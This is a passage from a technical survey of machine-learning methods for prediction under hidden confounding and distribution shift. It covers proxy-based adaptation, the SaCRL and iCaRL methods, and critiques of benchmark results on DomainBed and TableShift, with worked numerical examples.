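The weights no longer depend on X, so the predictor no longer uses the features as evidence about the confounder. In the readmission example, the adjusted prediction for a patient with high blood pressure at the first hospital is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%, while 50% of these patients return. The adjustment loses some accuracy there but protects against the link between income and blood pressure disappearing. The adjusted predictor is still fixed, and it does badly at the second hospital, where the link remains and 68% of these patients return.

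*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* covers the case where the confounder is missing from the training data too. Guessing it for each example introduces errors that make its correlation with the label look weaker than it is. Discarding many training examples can reduce this bias but leaves less data for the main classifier. The proposed method estimates the correlation separately, then chooses values of the confounder that match this estimate while keeping accuracy high. The experiments involved predicting Twitter users' locations and whether they smoked.

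*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) tested the original adjustment on clinical notes from several institutions, with the institution as the confounder. In the test sets, a larger share of the positive cases came from one institution or another than in training. The adjustment generally made the classifier more robust, but how much it helped depended on the direction of the shift and on whether the classifier used individual words or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries produced by a language model).

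### Recovering a confounder that nobody recorded

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adapt when neither hospital records U. The method needs two extra variables from the first hospital. One is a proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives, which can indicate income. The other is a concept C, such as a physician's summary. Within each group, the features influence the label only through C. The second hospital needs to supply only unlabeled features.

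Their result for discrete variables makes four main assumptions:

- Only the frequencies of U change, and every group at the second hospital also occurred at the first.
- Given U, the proxy is independent of everything else.
- Given U and C, the features contain no further information about the label.
- U has no more possible values than X or W does, the variables depend on U strongly enough to distinguish its values, and the label's rate differs between groups with the same C.

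To see how anyone could recover the groups without observing them, take patients who all have the same physician's summary. Unknown to the researcher, half have a low income. High blood pressure affects 80% of the low-income patients and 20% of the others, 90% and 30% live in a poor region, and 70% and 30% return to the hospital. The researcher sees only the combined figures. Half the patients have high blood pressure, 60% live in a poor region, and 39% have both characteristics. These figures go into a matrix A, and the same figures counting only readmitted patients go into a matrix B:

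A = [1, 0.60; 0.50, 0.39]

B = [0.50, 0.36; 0.31, 0.261]

A⁻¹B = [0.10, −0.18; 0.67, 0.90]

A semicolon separates the rows. Within each group, blood pressure, region and readmission are independent, so B mixes the same group patterns as A but weights each group by its readmission rate. Multiplying B by the inverse of A cancels the group sizes and the blood pressure figures, leaving only the readmission rates and the regional patterns.

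Multiplying the row (1, 0.9) by A⁻¹B gives (0.7, 0.63), which is 0.7 times the original row. Multiplying (1, 0.3) gives 0.3 times that row. No other row starting with 1 becomes a multiple of itself, so the matrix identifies two groups. One has a readmission rate of 70% and 90% of its patients in a poor region, while both figures are 30% for the other. If both groups had the same readmission rate, every row would become a multiple of itself and the calculation could not identify the groups.

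The rest of the procedure resembles correction for label shift, with U taking the place of the label:

1. Use the proxy frequencies in each group to calculate every other distribution that involves U, including P(U|X) and P(Y|X,U).
2. Find the group sizes that explain the new hospital's features. At the second hospital in the earlier example, 68% of patients have high blood pressure, so the low-income share is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%.
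3. Multiply each group's old probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

At the first hospital, half of the patients with high blood pressure had a low income. At the second, low income is four times as common and higher income a quarter as common, so the weights of the two groups change from 0.5 each to 2 and 0.125. Low-income patients therefore make up 2/2.125, or 94%, of those with high blood pressure, which gives the correct readmission rate of 68%. For a third hospital, only the last two steps need repeating, with no retraining.

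The calculation doesn't identify which group has the low income, but this doesn't matter for prediction because the formula sums over both groups. The matrix calculation becomes impractical for continuous data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a latent-variable model for such data in their experiments. The model outperformed corrections for covariate shift and label shift.

### Avoiding the reconstruction

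*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficult intermediate step of estimating the hidden groups by using proximal causal learning, a technique for estimating causal effects from proxies. The basic idea is to find a function of the proxy that has the same average as the label in every hidden group.

In the example with one physician's summary, this function is 0.77 for patients in a poor region and 0.10 for the others. It averages 70% in the low-income group and 30% in the other, so its average is also right for any mixture of the two. Finding the function requires no data on income. Among patients with high blood pressure, 78% live in a poor region and 62% return to the hospital, compared with 42% and 38% of the rest. These four numbers determine the function's two values.

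Tsai and colleagues estimate such functions in two stages with kernel methods, which can represent complicated curves. They cover both data with a concept variable and data from several environments with different distributions of U. Their estimator outperformed methods that explicitly recover the confounder.

A proxy may be too coarse to separate every value of U. For example, students and unemployed people may live in the same neighborhoods but have different chances of readmission. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) groups these values into latent equivalent classes and treats each environment as a mixture of the classes. The method identifies a unique predictor if the environments vary enough to satisfy a rank condition. It had a lower squared error than competing methods on image, health and census datasets with synthetic or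 partly synthetic shifts. The proxy still can't reveal a change in the mix of students and unemployed people within one class.

### One expert for each hidden group

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one extra variable and no concept. The method trains a mixture of experts, a model with several sub-predictors (the experts) and a gate that weights them. Each expert learns the relation between features and label for one value of the hidden confounder.

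Training first fits an encoder, which estimates the probability of each hidden group from the features, and a decoder, which predicts the proxy from the group. It then fits the experts, using the encoder's probabilities as the gate. In a new environment, the model estimates how common each group has become and adjusts the gate accordingly, without needing the proxy. Several training datasets can replace the proxy, and only one of them needs labels. A health authority could combine labeled records from one center with unlabeled records from others, as long as the centers differ in their patients' socioeconomic status.

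Like the matrix method, this works only if the new environment contains no hidden group that was absent in training. The proxy must also be discrete, although users can bin a continuous one. Given the group, the proxy must be independent of the features, and its distribution must differ across groups in enough ways to distinguish them.

Even then, a single proxy can leave the groups ambiguous. Suppose the share of patients who live in a poor region ranges from 30% to 90% depending on their other features. The same data could come from two hidden groups with shares of exactly 30% and 90%, or from groups with shares of 20% and 100% if no patient's features identify their group with certainty.

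Prashant and colleagues exclude most of this ambiguity by assuming that for every group, some patients' features indicate membership with probability at least η, where η is above one half. They prove that any two solutions satisfying the assumptions then agree, apart from the names of the groups, to within an error on the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is about 0.01 for η = 0.99, but it is 2 for η = 0.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. They argue that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, if each new feature adds enough information about the group. That is plausible for images or long medical records, but hard to verify when nobody has observed the groups.

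The reported results are better than those of existing methods on synthetic and real data. These experiments test the whole system, so good accuracy doesn't confirm that the experts correspond to actual values of the confounder.

### What the new environment must supply

The main objection to adaptation is that it needs information that may not exist. Every method above that recalculates the weights needs a batch of data from the new environment, and Prashant and colleagues note that the approach of Tsai and colleagues also needs the proxy to be observed there. A hospital can't estimate the makeup of its population from its first patient, but it can use an invariant or bounded predictor immediately.

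Defenders of adaptive predictors can reply that unlabeled records accumulate quickly and that even a small batch may help. With 50 patients from the second hospital, an estimate of the 80% low-income share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the estimate were 69%, the predicted readmission rate for patients with high blood pressure would be 66% instead of the correct 68%. The old predictor would predict 50%. A hospital could begin with a robust predictor and switch to an adaptive one when it has enough records.

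A larger batch doesn't help if something other than U has changed. If the second hospital's blood pressure monitors read too high, the procedure would attribute the extra cases to low income and raise its predictions for everyone. The adapted predictor could be worse than the old one. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024) describes a related tradeoff for its tuning parameter, where a low setting may absorb hidden confounding and improve predictions only in domains similar to the training data.

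New values of U are also difficult to handle, because no expert has learned the relation that applies to them. In nonlinear simulations where the training and test values of U overlapped little, a network using X alone predicted poorly. Adding summary statistics of each environment's features improved its predictions, but adding proxies improved them much more.

Reddy, Verma and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that boosting can reduce the need for explicit adaptation. Boosting builds a predictor from many weak ones, such as small decision trees, each of which adds to those before it. They argue that boosting implicitly sorts the data into environments that are robust to shifts in the confounder U. Their theorem assumes that every weak predictor adds at least some minimum amount of information about the label. The corollary about U also assumes that information about the label brings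 a proportional amount of information about U, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Boosting is flexible enough to fit patterns that exist only because of the confounder, and these patterns may fail when the confounding changes. The method assumes that the confounder affects many features at once, so its effect should be strongest along the directions in which the features vary most together. It slows learning along those directions and stops training before the model has learned them. If those directions also contain the best evidence about U, suppressing them discards information that an adaptive predictor would need.

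## Whether the causal graph can be known or learned from data

Every strategy so far relies on someone knowing at least part of the causal graph, and researchers disagree about the graph even for ordinary image classification. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many datasets, including human-labeled images, may contain no anticausal features. In their account, a person who labels a photograph of a cow extracts the causal features from the pixels and ignores the background, so the image causes the label. Wang and Veitch, however, write that the benchmarks mostly have an anticausal structure, in which the class affects the image, as a disease affects a photograph of the retina.

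If the image causes the label, annotators should respond to the same visible features in the same way everywhere, so the distribution of the label given the representation should be invariant. If the class causes the image, cows should look alike everywhere, so the distribution of the representation given the label should be invariant instead. Wang and Veitch complain that benchmark comparisons often leave out the methods that enforce this second invariance.

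Suppose that in every collection of photographs, annotators label 95% of long-horned animals and 60% of short-horned animals as cows. Long-horned animals make up 80% of one collection and 20% of another. Among animals labeled "cow", 86% have long horns in the first collection and 28% in the second. A penalty on differences within classes would push a network to ignore horn length, although annotators respond to it identically in both collections. If the class instead causes the image and only the share of cows changes, IRM's constraint similarly pushes the network to ignore useful features, as it did with the mark on the scan. The dispute over causal direction matters most for ambiguous images, because a representation that identifies the label without error can satisfy both invariances.

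Wang and Veitch support the anticausal reading by citing a comparison by Wiles and colleagues in which learned data augmentation consistently improved performance. Wang and Veitch interpret this augmentation as a way to make the representation invariant given the label. This evidence is indirect, because a method can do well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to causal direction.

In a third reading, a latent concept C causes both the image and the label. For example, the animal in front of the camera determines the pixels, and also the caption if the photographer wrote it from memory. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a general version of this idea, the "Agnostic Hypothesis", which says that hidden causal factors affect both inputs and outcomes.

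Under this reading, both invariances can fail. Suppose a cow-like outline appears in 80% of photographs of cows and 20% of photographs of other animals, and captions are right 90% of the time. If cows make up half of one collection and 10% of another, 74% of the images with the outline are captioned "cow" in the first collection and 35% in the second. The outline appears in 74% of the images captioned "cow" in the first and 50% in the second. With perfect captions, the outline would appear in 80% of the images captioned "cow" in both collections, and the task would behave like an anticausal one.

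Knowing how someone built a dataset can help choose between these readings. A person who draws a giraffe on request starts from the label, while a person who names the animal in a photograph starts from the image. A benchmark that combines drawings and photographs may contain both kinds of example, in which case no single arrow between image and label is right for the whole dataset.

### Letting the data choose the invariance

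Behnam and Wang try to avoid this dispute by choosing the invariance during training. Their method, Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning (SaCRL), appeared in October 2026 and generalizes ACIA, which assumes that the label causes the features. SaCRL has three candidate graphs (anticausal, confounded-descendant and confounded-outcome), each with a matching invariance. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the right invariance and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

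To measure how badly a representation violates each invariance, SaCRL uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This number is high when pairs of examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. With a suitable measure of similarity, called a kernel, it is zero only if the two variables are independent. The three violations are:

- **Anticausal, V₁:** Predict the representation and the environment from the label, then measure the dependence between the two sets of prediction errors.
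- **Confounded-descendant, V₂:** Predict the label and the environment from the representation, then do the same.
- **Confounded-outcome, V₃:** Measure the dependence between the representation and the environment directly.

SaCRL then gives each graph a weight:

α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j)

If three graphs have violations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, their weights at β = 1 are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. At β = 50, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. In a typical run, β rises from 1 to 50, so the weight is spread across all three graphs at first and later concentrates on one. Training minimizes the average loss in the worst half of the environments plus a penalty that approximates the smallest violation. After training, SaCRL reports the graph with the smallest violation.

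Choosing the graph gradually seems to help. In a synthetic test with 2,000 examples, SaCRL found the right graph in 89.0% of runs, compared with 79.5% for a version that committed to the graph with the smallest violation at every step. Early estimates are noisy, and that version often committed to the wrong graph.

### What the identification theorem requires

Behnam and Wang prove that SaCRL finds the right graph with a probability of at least

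1 − 6 exp(−nη² / (2048κ⁴))

where n is the number of examples per environment and κ limits the size of the kernel. The gap η is the smallest violation of a wrong invariance among representations that predict nearly as well as possible. With κ = 1, as for the common Gaussian kernel, and η = 0.1, the bound reaches 95% only at about 980,000 examples per environment. The synthetic tests needed far fewer, so the formula mainly shows that graphs with similar implications are hard to tell apart.

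The theorem assumes that one of the three graphs is true and that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It also requires P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) to all differ between environments. The tests for V₁ and V₂ assume additive noise as well, meaning that each predicted variable is a function of the conditioning variable plus noise that is independent of the conditioning variable.

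Requiring P(X|Y) to differ can lead to rejecting the correct graph. Behnam and Wang suggest checking the environments before training and dropping the anticausal graph if P(X|Y) doesn't vary detectably. But in the ten hospitals with the same scanner and different disease rates, P(X|Y) was constant because the disease caused the images and nothing else changed, so the check would drop the anticausal graph even though it is correct. The check is useful for skipping a constraint that already holds, but not for learning which graph is true.

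Additive noise is also a poor description of yes-or-no labels, because an outcome with probability 0.5 varies more around its average than one with probability 0.95. Suppose a sign appears in half the patients at each of two equally large hospitals. At the first, 90% of patients with the sign and 10% of the others are sick. At the second, the percentages are reversed. Over both hospitals, half of the patients are sick whether or not they have the sign, so the sign doesn't help predict the label. Half the patients at each hospital are sick too, so the prediction errors are unrelated to the hospital, and V₂ is zero. V₁ and V₃ are also zero by the same symmetry. SaCRL's scores would therefore show no violation of any invariance, even though the sign's relationship to the illness reverses between hospitals. Training might ignore this sign anyway, because it doesn't improve pooled predictions,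 but the example shows that a zero score doesn't establish the invariance when the noise assumption fails.

### Why the choice depends on the prediction loss

A representation that gives every image the same output is independent of the environment, both overall and within each class, so V₁ and V₃ are zero. V₂ then measures whether the label itself depends on the environment, and it is zero only if the label is equally common in every environment, although Behnam and Wang state that all three violations are zero. The violations alone would therefore favor a useless representation whenever disease rates differ, and only the prediction loss prevents this.

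The theorem handles the problem by allowing only representations that predict nearly as well as possible in the worst training environment. In practice, the user has to balance the loss against the penalty. When Behnam and Wang fixed the penalty's weight at 0.1 in the synthetic test, SaCRL found the right graph in 72.5% of runs instead of 89.0%. With a weight of 5, it found the right graph in 88.5% of runs, but its accuracy in the new environment was 81.0%, compared with 84.2% for the default weight of 1.

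A more serious difficulty is that stable features are not always among the best predictors in training. On the original Colored MNIST, color predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, even in the training environment where color is less predictive. The proof assumes that the stable features predict nearly as well as any others, within a tolerance that depends on how much the environments differ. This assumption is plausible when the shortcut adds no information, as in the tasks that Makar and colleagues study, but doubtful when the shortcut improves training accuracy.

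SaCRL uses the same three violations to compute its penalty and to choose the graph. Training mainly reduces whichever violation is already smallest, and SaCRL then infers the graph from the smallest violation. A small early difference between the violations can therefore grow during training, so the final choice is not an independent test of the graph.

### Whether three graphs are enough

Wang and Veitch prove that their three families are exhaustive, but only for shifts in a hidden variable U that does not confound the stable features and the label. Behnam and Wang claim that the same three structures are exhaustive under two conditions they call mild: the learner observes only the features, label and environment, and the environment acts through hidden confounders instead of directly changing the relation between features and label.

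These conditions omit the requirement that the stable features and the label be unconfounded. In the drug example, severity U affected both the dose X and the improvement Y, and the hospitals differed only in how severity varied. That graph meets both conditions but belongs to none of the three families. A graph in which a concept causes both image and label is another exception, because the argument that the families are exhaustive covers an arrow from X to Y or from Y to X, but not the case with no arrow between them.

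Behnam and Wang also define the anticausal graph differently, as Y → X ← E. The environment then acts directly on the features, which conflicts with their own second condition. Their proof uses a different graph, in which the environment acts on U and U acts on the label, as in Wang and Veitch. This difference matters because if the environment affected only some of the features and never the label, the remaining features would satisfy all three invariances, and the anticausal graph could not be identified from the data.

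Even the paper's opening example fits the families poorly. It classifies vital signs that respond to a disease as confounded outcomes, but in that family the stable features cause the label. It also classifies biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis as confounded descendants, but this is the hidden confounding that Wang and Veitch exclude, unless the gene affects the disease only through the biomarker.

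As a partial safeguard, SaCRL compares the smallest violation with the values obtained after shuffling the environment labels. If the violation is too large to be due to chance, Behnam and Wang advise treating the chosen graph as only the closest of the three. An extension chooses a graph for each feature separately and can also conclude that none fits.

### How well SaCRL recovers graphs

SaCRL chose the correct graph in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000, using synthetic data from the three graphs with ten features and three environments. In these tests, the candidate list included the true graph by design.

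In a better test, Behnam and Wang simulated data from three published causal networks, two medical and one about proteins in cells, and built five tasks. SaCRL chose the right graph in 75% to 95% of 20 runs on each task. Always choosing the most common graph would have been right for three of the five. None of the tasks was anticausal, so this test can't show whether SaCRL recognizes anticausal tasks, which Wang and Veitch consider typical of benchmarks.

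The results on images concern accuracy in an environment absent from training. CIRCE is a method that always enforces representation-given-label invariance, and OfficeHome contains 65 kinds of object in four styles:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CIRCE | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2% | 21.3% | 10.3% | 45.2% |
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
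| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

SaCRL leads on all four, but its 45.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST is worse than guessing between the two labels and far below IRM's result in the original experiment. CIRCE enforces the invariance that SaCRL usually selected, yet it is only as accurate as a predictor that uses color alone. The gap between SaCRL and CIRCE must therefore come from something other than the choice of invariance.

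Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL identified the anticausal graph in 92% of runs on this task. The accuracies are based on five runs, which cannot give a rate of 92%, so the figure must come from a different set of runs. It is also unclear which graph would be correct. In the original task, color is an anticausal feature, but the digit causes the label, so the task as a whole is not anticausal. Because the label is about equally common in both environments, the digit's shape satisfies all three invariances. Behnam and Wang also found that identification was unstable with only two training environments, the number used here.

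On the other three datasets, the team chose the penalty's weight from four values based on accuracy in the test environment. ERM has no penalty weight to tune, so part of SaCRL's lead may come from this tuning. All the methods used a fixed pretrained network to extract features. When Behnam and Wang instead trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, SaCRL reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

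PACS also gives the most direct evidence about the dispute over image labels, because SaCRL chose a graph for each set of three training styles:

| Style left out | Graph chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Confounded-descendant | 0.68 |
| Paintings | Anticausal | 0.59 |
| Cartoons | Confounded-descendant | 0.52 |
| Sketches | Anticausal | 0.63 |

If one graph described all four styles, SaCRL's answer should not depend on which style is left out. Behnam and Wang take the variation in its answers as a sign that the method responds to the data rather than defaulting to one answer. It could equally mean that the styles have different graphs or that the violations depend on something other than the graph. Even the smallest violation was statistically significant in all four cases (p < 0.05), so none of the three invariances held exactly for the learned representation. The experiment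 therefore doesn't support either side of the dispute.

### What happens when no candidate is true

Behnam and Wang let X and Y influence each other, which violates the assumption that one of the three graphs is true. A parameter ν controls the mix, from 0 (X causes Y) to 1 (Y causes X). At ν = 0.25, SaCRL chose the confounded-descendant graph in four of five runs, and its accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 34.4% for ERM. At ν = 0.75, it chose the anticausal graph in four of five runs, and its accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 98.5% for ERM.

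At ν = 0.5, neither direction dominates. SaCRL reached 73.9%, ahead of CIRCE at 66.5% and ERM at 61.2%. The two leading graphs had nearly equal average weights, about 0.42 each, which correctly reflects the uncertainty. Yet all five runs selected the confounded-descendant graph. They did so again when the environments were almost identical, and SaCRL still beat ERM by 57.2% to 50.2%.

SaCRL can evidently improve predictions without finding the true graph, so neither better accuracy nor agreement between runs is good evidence that the chosen graph is right.

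### Recovering the latent variables first

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu and colleagues propose a more detailed way to learn the graph. Their method, invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL), first recovers the variables behind an image, which ICP can't do, and then identifies which of them cause the label.

The method has three stages:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few latent variables and reconstructs the input from them. The label and the environment serve as additional information.
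2. Use independence relations to determine which latent variables are direct causes of the label.
3. Train a classifier on those causes alone.

The first stage is difficult because many sets of latent variables can reproduce the same images. An earlier theory of identifiable autoencoders solved this by assuming factorization, meaning that the latent variables are independent given the additional information. But if two variables both cause the label, conditioning on the label makes them dependent, as with pneumonia and broken hips on the hospital ward. The factorization assumption therefore conflicts with many of the graphs that iCaRL is meant to cover. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces it with the weaker assumption that, given the label and the environment, the latent variables follow a distribution from a general exponential family, a broad class that allows them to depend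 on one another. Under further conditions, the autoencoder recovers the variables up to simple transformations.

The same kind of dependence can help the second stage distinguish causes from effects without anyone specifying the arrows in advance. Conditioning on the label makes its unrelated causes dependent but removes the dependence between effects that only the label connects. Lu and colleagues prove that their procedure can find all the direct causes, and they extend IRM's guarantee to nonlinear representations and classifiers.

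iCaRL requires a good deal of prior knowledge about the graph. The process that turns latent variables into images must be the same in every environment, so a new camera can affect the images only by changing a latent variable. The label's distribution given its causes, or at least its average given them, must also stay the same. In a purely anticausal problem such as detecting retinopathy, the label has no causes among the latent variables, so this condition requires the disease to be equally common at every clinic. iCaRL can't be used to discover that a task with changing disease rates is anticausal, because its assumptions rule that out.

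Lu and colleagues also assume that no unobserved confounder links the latent variables, the label, the image and the environment. In the drug example, the autoencoder would have to recover severity itself from the patient's record, and iCaRL offers no guarantee if the record contains no information about severity.

### What the training environments can rule out

Comparing environments tells us most about the causal graph when label frequencies differ between them. An informative but imperfect representation can then satisfy at most one of the three invariances, so the data can rule out at least two of them for that representation. When the frequencies are equal, a stable feature may satisfy all three, and the data then don't determine the direction of the arrow. A developer could assume either graph, get good results in every training environment, and discover the difference only when the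 label becomes rarer.

Ruling out an invariance for one representation doesn't rule it out for all of them. In the earlier example with two hospitals, a real sign of disease satisfied representation-given-label invariance, while a scanner tag satisfied label-given-representation invariance by coincidence. Both predicted the disease well, but they implied different graphs. SaCRL's theorem excludes such coincidences by assumption. But a flexible network can create them when there are few environments, as Rosenfeld and colleagues showed with combinations of unstable features that look invariant. PACS provides three training styles, and an image may have far more than three unstable features.

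Adding environments reduces this risk only if they differ in new ways, and even then a method cannot select a graph that is not among its candidates.

Researchers can sometimes learn from an experiment what they can't learn by comparing environments. For example, they can alter the shape of an animal in an image and ask the annotators to label it again. If the original labels came from looking at the image, the new labels will be different. Similarly, editing an X-ray will change a radiologist's report but not the result of a biopsy. A few hundred new labels are enough to establish the arrow between image and label, but they don't show whether a hidden variable also affects both.

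## Whether invariant features predict better on real data

Invariant methods have had their clearest successes on data in which researchers planted a shortcut, such as Colored MNIST. In broader comparisons, ERM has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. DomainBed had seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing an algorithm's settings. Carefully implemented ERM performed about as well as the best specialized methods on all seven datasets.

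They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. IRM, for example, needs a penalty weight λ. Choosing λ by accuracy in the training environments would favor λ = 0 on Colored MNIST, because color helps predict the label in those environments. Accuracy in the test environment would be a better guide, but a hospital that has labels from that environment is no longer predicting for an unseen one.

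### Sorting features by causal role

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal argument more directly on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. They sorted the features into causal, arguably causal, anticausal and other. According to Reddy and colleagues, a feature counts as causal only if its influence on the label is well established and the label is unlikely to influence it. Arguably causal features include probable causes and features that may both affect the label and respond to it.

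Models that used all the features predicted better than models restricted to the causal or arguably causal ones, both in the training environments and in new ones. The result in new environments is unexpected, because a predictor built on causes is supposed to be somewhat less accurate in training but more accurate elsewhere.

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks from TableShift, a tabular benchmark, with five methods. XGBoost, a boosting method, and the plain neural network are both forms of ERM. GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst training environment, and V-REx penalizes the variance of the loss between environments. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

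| Method | Training environments, all features | New environments, all features | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, causal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 77.00 | 76.72 | 69.92 |
| Neural network | 83.64 | 73.29 | 73.84 | 69.70 |
| GroupDRO | 78.40 | 72.28 | 73.49 | 69.61 |
| IRM | 71.17 | 64.89 | 62.96 | 61.21 |
| V-REx | 59.74 | 63.06 | 63.53 | 56.62 |

(The arguably causal set includes the causal one. The text describes these as averages over six datasets, while a caption says eight.)

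The causal features alone did worst in every row. Adding the arguably causal features raises XGBoost's accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding the remaining features raises it by only another 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features slightly lowers accuracy in new environments. The averages are therefore good evidence against using only the well-established causes, but weak evidence for using every feature.

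### What tuning changes

The table doesn't reliably show which method is best. Each entry averages over five random choices of settings, and the penalty methods have an extra setting that can make them perform badly. V-REx's penalty weight, for example, could be anything from 0.1 to 100. V-REx had barely learned the tasks, with 59.74% accuracy in its training environments, so its result is little evidence about how an invariant predictor generalizes.

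An appendix gives tuned results for three of the methods on five datasets. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and dataset and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy in the training environments. They did not include XGBoost or V-REx. Accuracies in the new environments, again in percent, were:

| Dataset | Neural network | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75 | 57.60 | 50.85 |
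| Food stamps | 82.00 | 81.41 | 78.01 |
| Diabetes | 83.22 | 82.90 | 43.48 |
| Income | 81.46 | 80.16 | 60.20 |
| Unemployment | 96.04 | 96.10 | 94.84 |
| Average | 80.89 | 79.64 | 65.48 |

GroupDRO is now close to the neural network, but IRM is still 15 points behind. More than half of that gap comes from diabetes, where IRM's accuracy over five runs had a mean of 43.48% and a standard deviation of 31.9 points. If 82.6% of the people in the new environment don't have diabetes, IRM would get exactly these figures by predicting "no diabetes" for everyone in two runs and "diabetes" for everyone in the other three. The same split reproduces the figures for the training environments if 87.3% of people there don't have diabetes.

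On food stamps, income and unemployment, IRM's standard deviation was 0.00, which is what constant predictions would give. IRM therefore seems to have ignored the features on at least four of the five datasets. One possible reason is that outputting zero for everyone satisfies the IRMv1 penalty. But IRM with a very small penalty is almost the same as ERM, so a wide enough search should have found a setting that performed about as well as the neural network. These numbers look more like the result of failed training than a loss in performance from relying on invariant features.

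Accuracy is also a weak measure on the diabetes data because one label is rare. If the reconstruction is right, the neural network's 83.22% is only 0.6 points higher than the accuracy of predicting that everyone is healthy.

### An estimate above its maximum

Reddy and colleagues attribute ERM's success to hidden confounding. As evidence, they estimate how much the distributions of features and label differ between environments. One of their measures is concept shift, I(Y;E|X), the information that the environment adds about the label once the features are known. Their estimates of it lie between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets.

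These values are impossible. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of uncertainty, so nothing can provide more than one bit of information about it. Their other estimates also imply much smaller values, because the four quantities must satisfy

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E)

| Dataset | Reported concept shift | Implied by the other three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 |
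| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Public coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 |

The reported standard deviations are tiny, and every estimate is significantly above zero. But those checks used random subsets of the same data, so they can't detect an error that recurs in every subset. The implied values may be wrong too, since they come from the same estimation software.

Even correct estimates would not prove that hidden confounding exists. If states differ in household incomes and in their rules for food stamps, all four quantities can be positive without a hidden common cause. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions, such as local economic conditions, are plausible, but nobody measured whether they affected the results.

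The paper also gives as evidence a "sign consistency" score, which the main text describes as how often a quantity moves in the helpful direction when accuracy improves. But the formula in the appendix doesn't include accuracy, and depends only on whether the quantity moves in that direction when the model gets more features. Information about the label within environments should usually increase in that case, with or without a confounder, because extra features can't reduce the information available.

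### Competing explanations for the benchmark results

Hidden confounding could still explain why adding the extra features improves accuracy in new environments, if those features are proxies for a confounder. It does not explain why XGBoost beats IRM when both have the same features, especially if IRM failed to train.

Another possible explanation is that the causal lists are incomplete. The theory requires all the direct causes, but Nastl and Hardt's strictest list leaves out any cause whose status is uncertain. XGBoost's large gain from the arguably causal features fits this explanation, but it also fits confounding, because an arguably causal feature may really be a proxy. Nastl and Hardt found that models predicted better with all features than with even the longer list, but that list may be incomplete too, because a dataset may not record every cause.

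The environments may also affect the target directly, which violates the theory's assumptions. In the unemployment task, the environments are levels of education, which probably affects employment directly. That adds an arrow from E to Y, so the guarantee for a predictor built on causes no longer applies unless education is one of its features. Different state rules for food stamps create the same problem. A poor result for the causal features on such tasks is consistent with the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem's conditions are uncommon in the data people use.

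A fourth explanation is that the shifts were too mild to make unstable features harmful. In the drug example, the causal slope predicted worse than a slope of zero until the new hospital's extra variation in doses exceeded a certain size. The TableShift averages show a similar pattern. XGBoost loses 8.2 points in new environments with all the features and 11.3 points with only the causal ones. If the extra features had become misleading, we would expect a larger loss with all the features than with only the causal ones.

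Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks don't test reliance on spurious correlations. The tabular tasks give this view some support. According to Reddy and colleagues, 11 of the 16 tasks have features that cause the label but no anticausal features, which are features the label causes. The other five have only a few anticausal features, so a comparison on these tasks can show little about whether such features are dangerous.

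Adding a single environment to a benchmark can also change how robust an algorithm looks. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this with Colored MNIST. Color was positively associated with the label in two environments, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and negatively associated with it in the third, at 90%. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding another environment with a positive association left this gap in place. Adding one with a negative association of 80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the training data now included a negative association.

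Mild shifts and a lack of harmful shortcuts seem to explain more of the tabular results than hidden confounding does, though the evidence is indirect. The explanations can also apply together, since a task can have an incomplete list of causes, a hidden confounder and a shift too small for either to matter much.

### Findings that would separate the four positions

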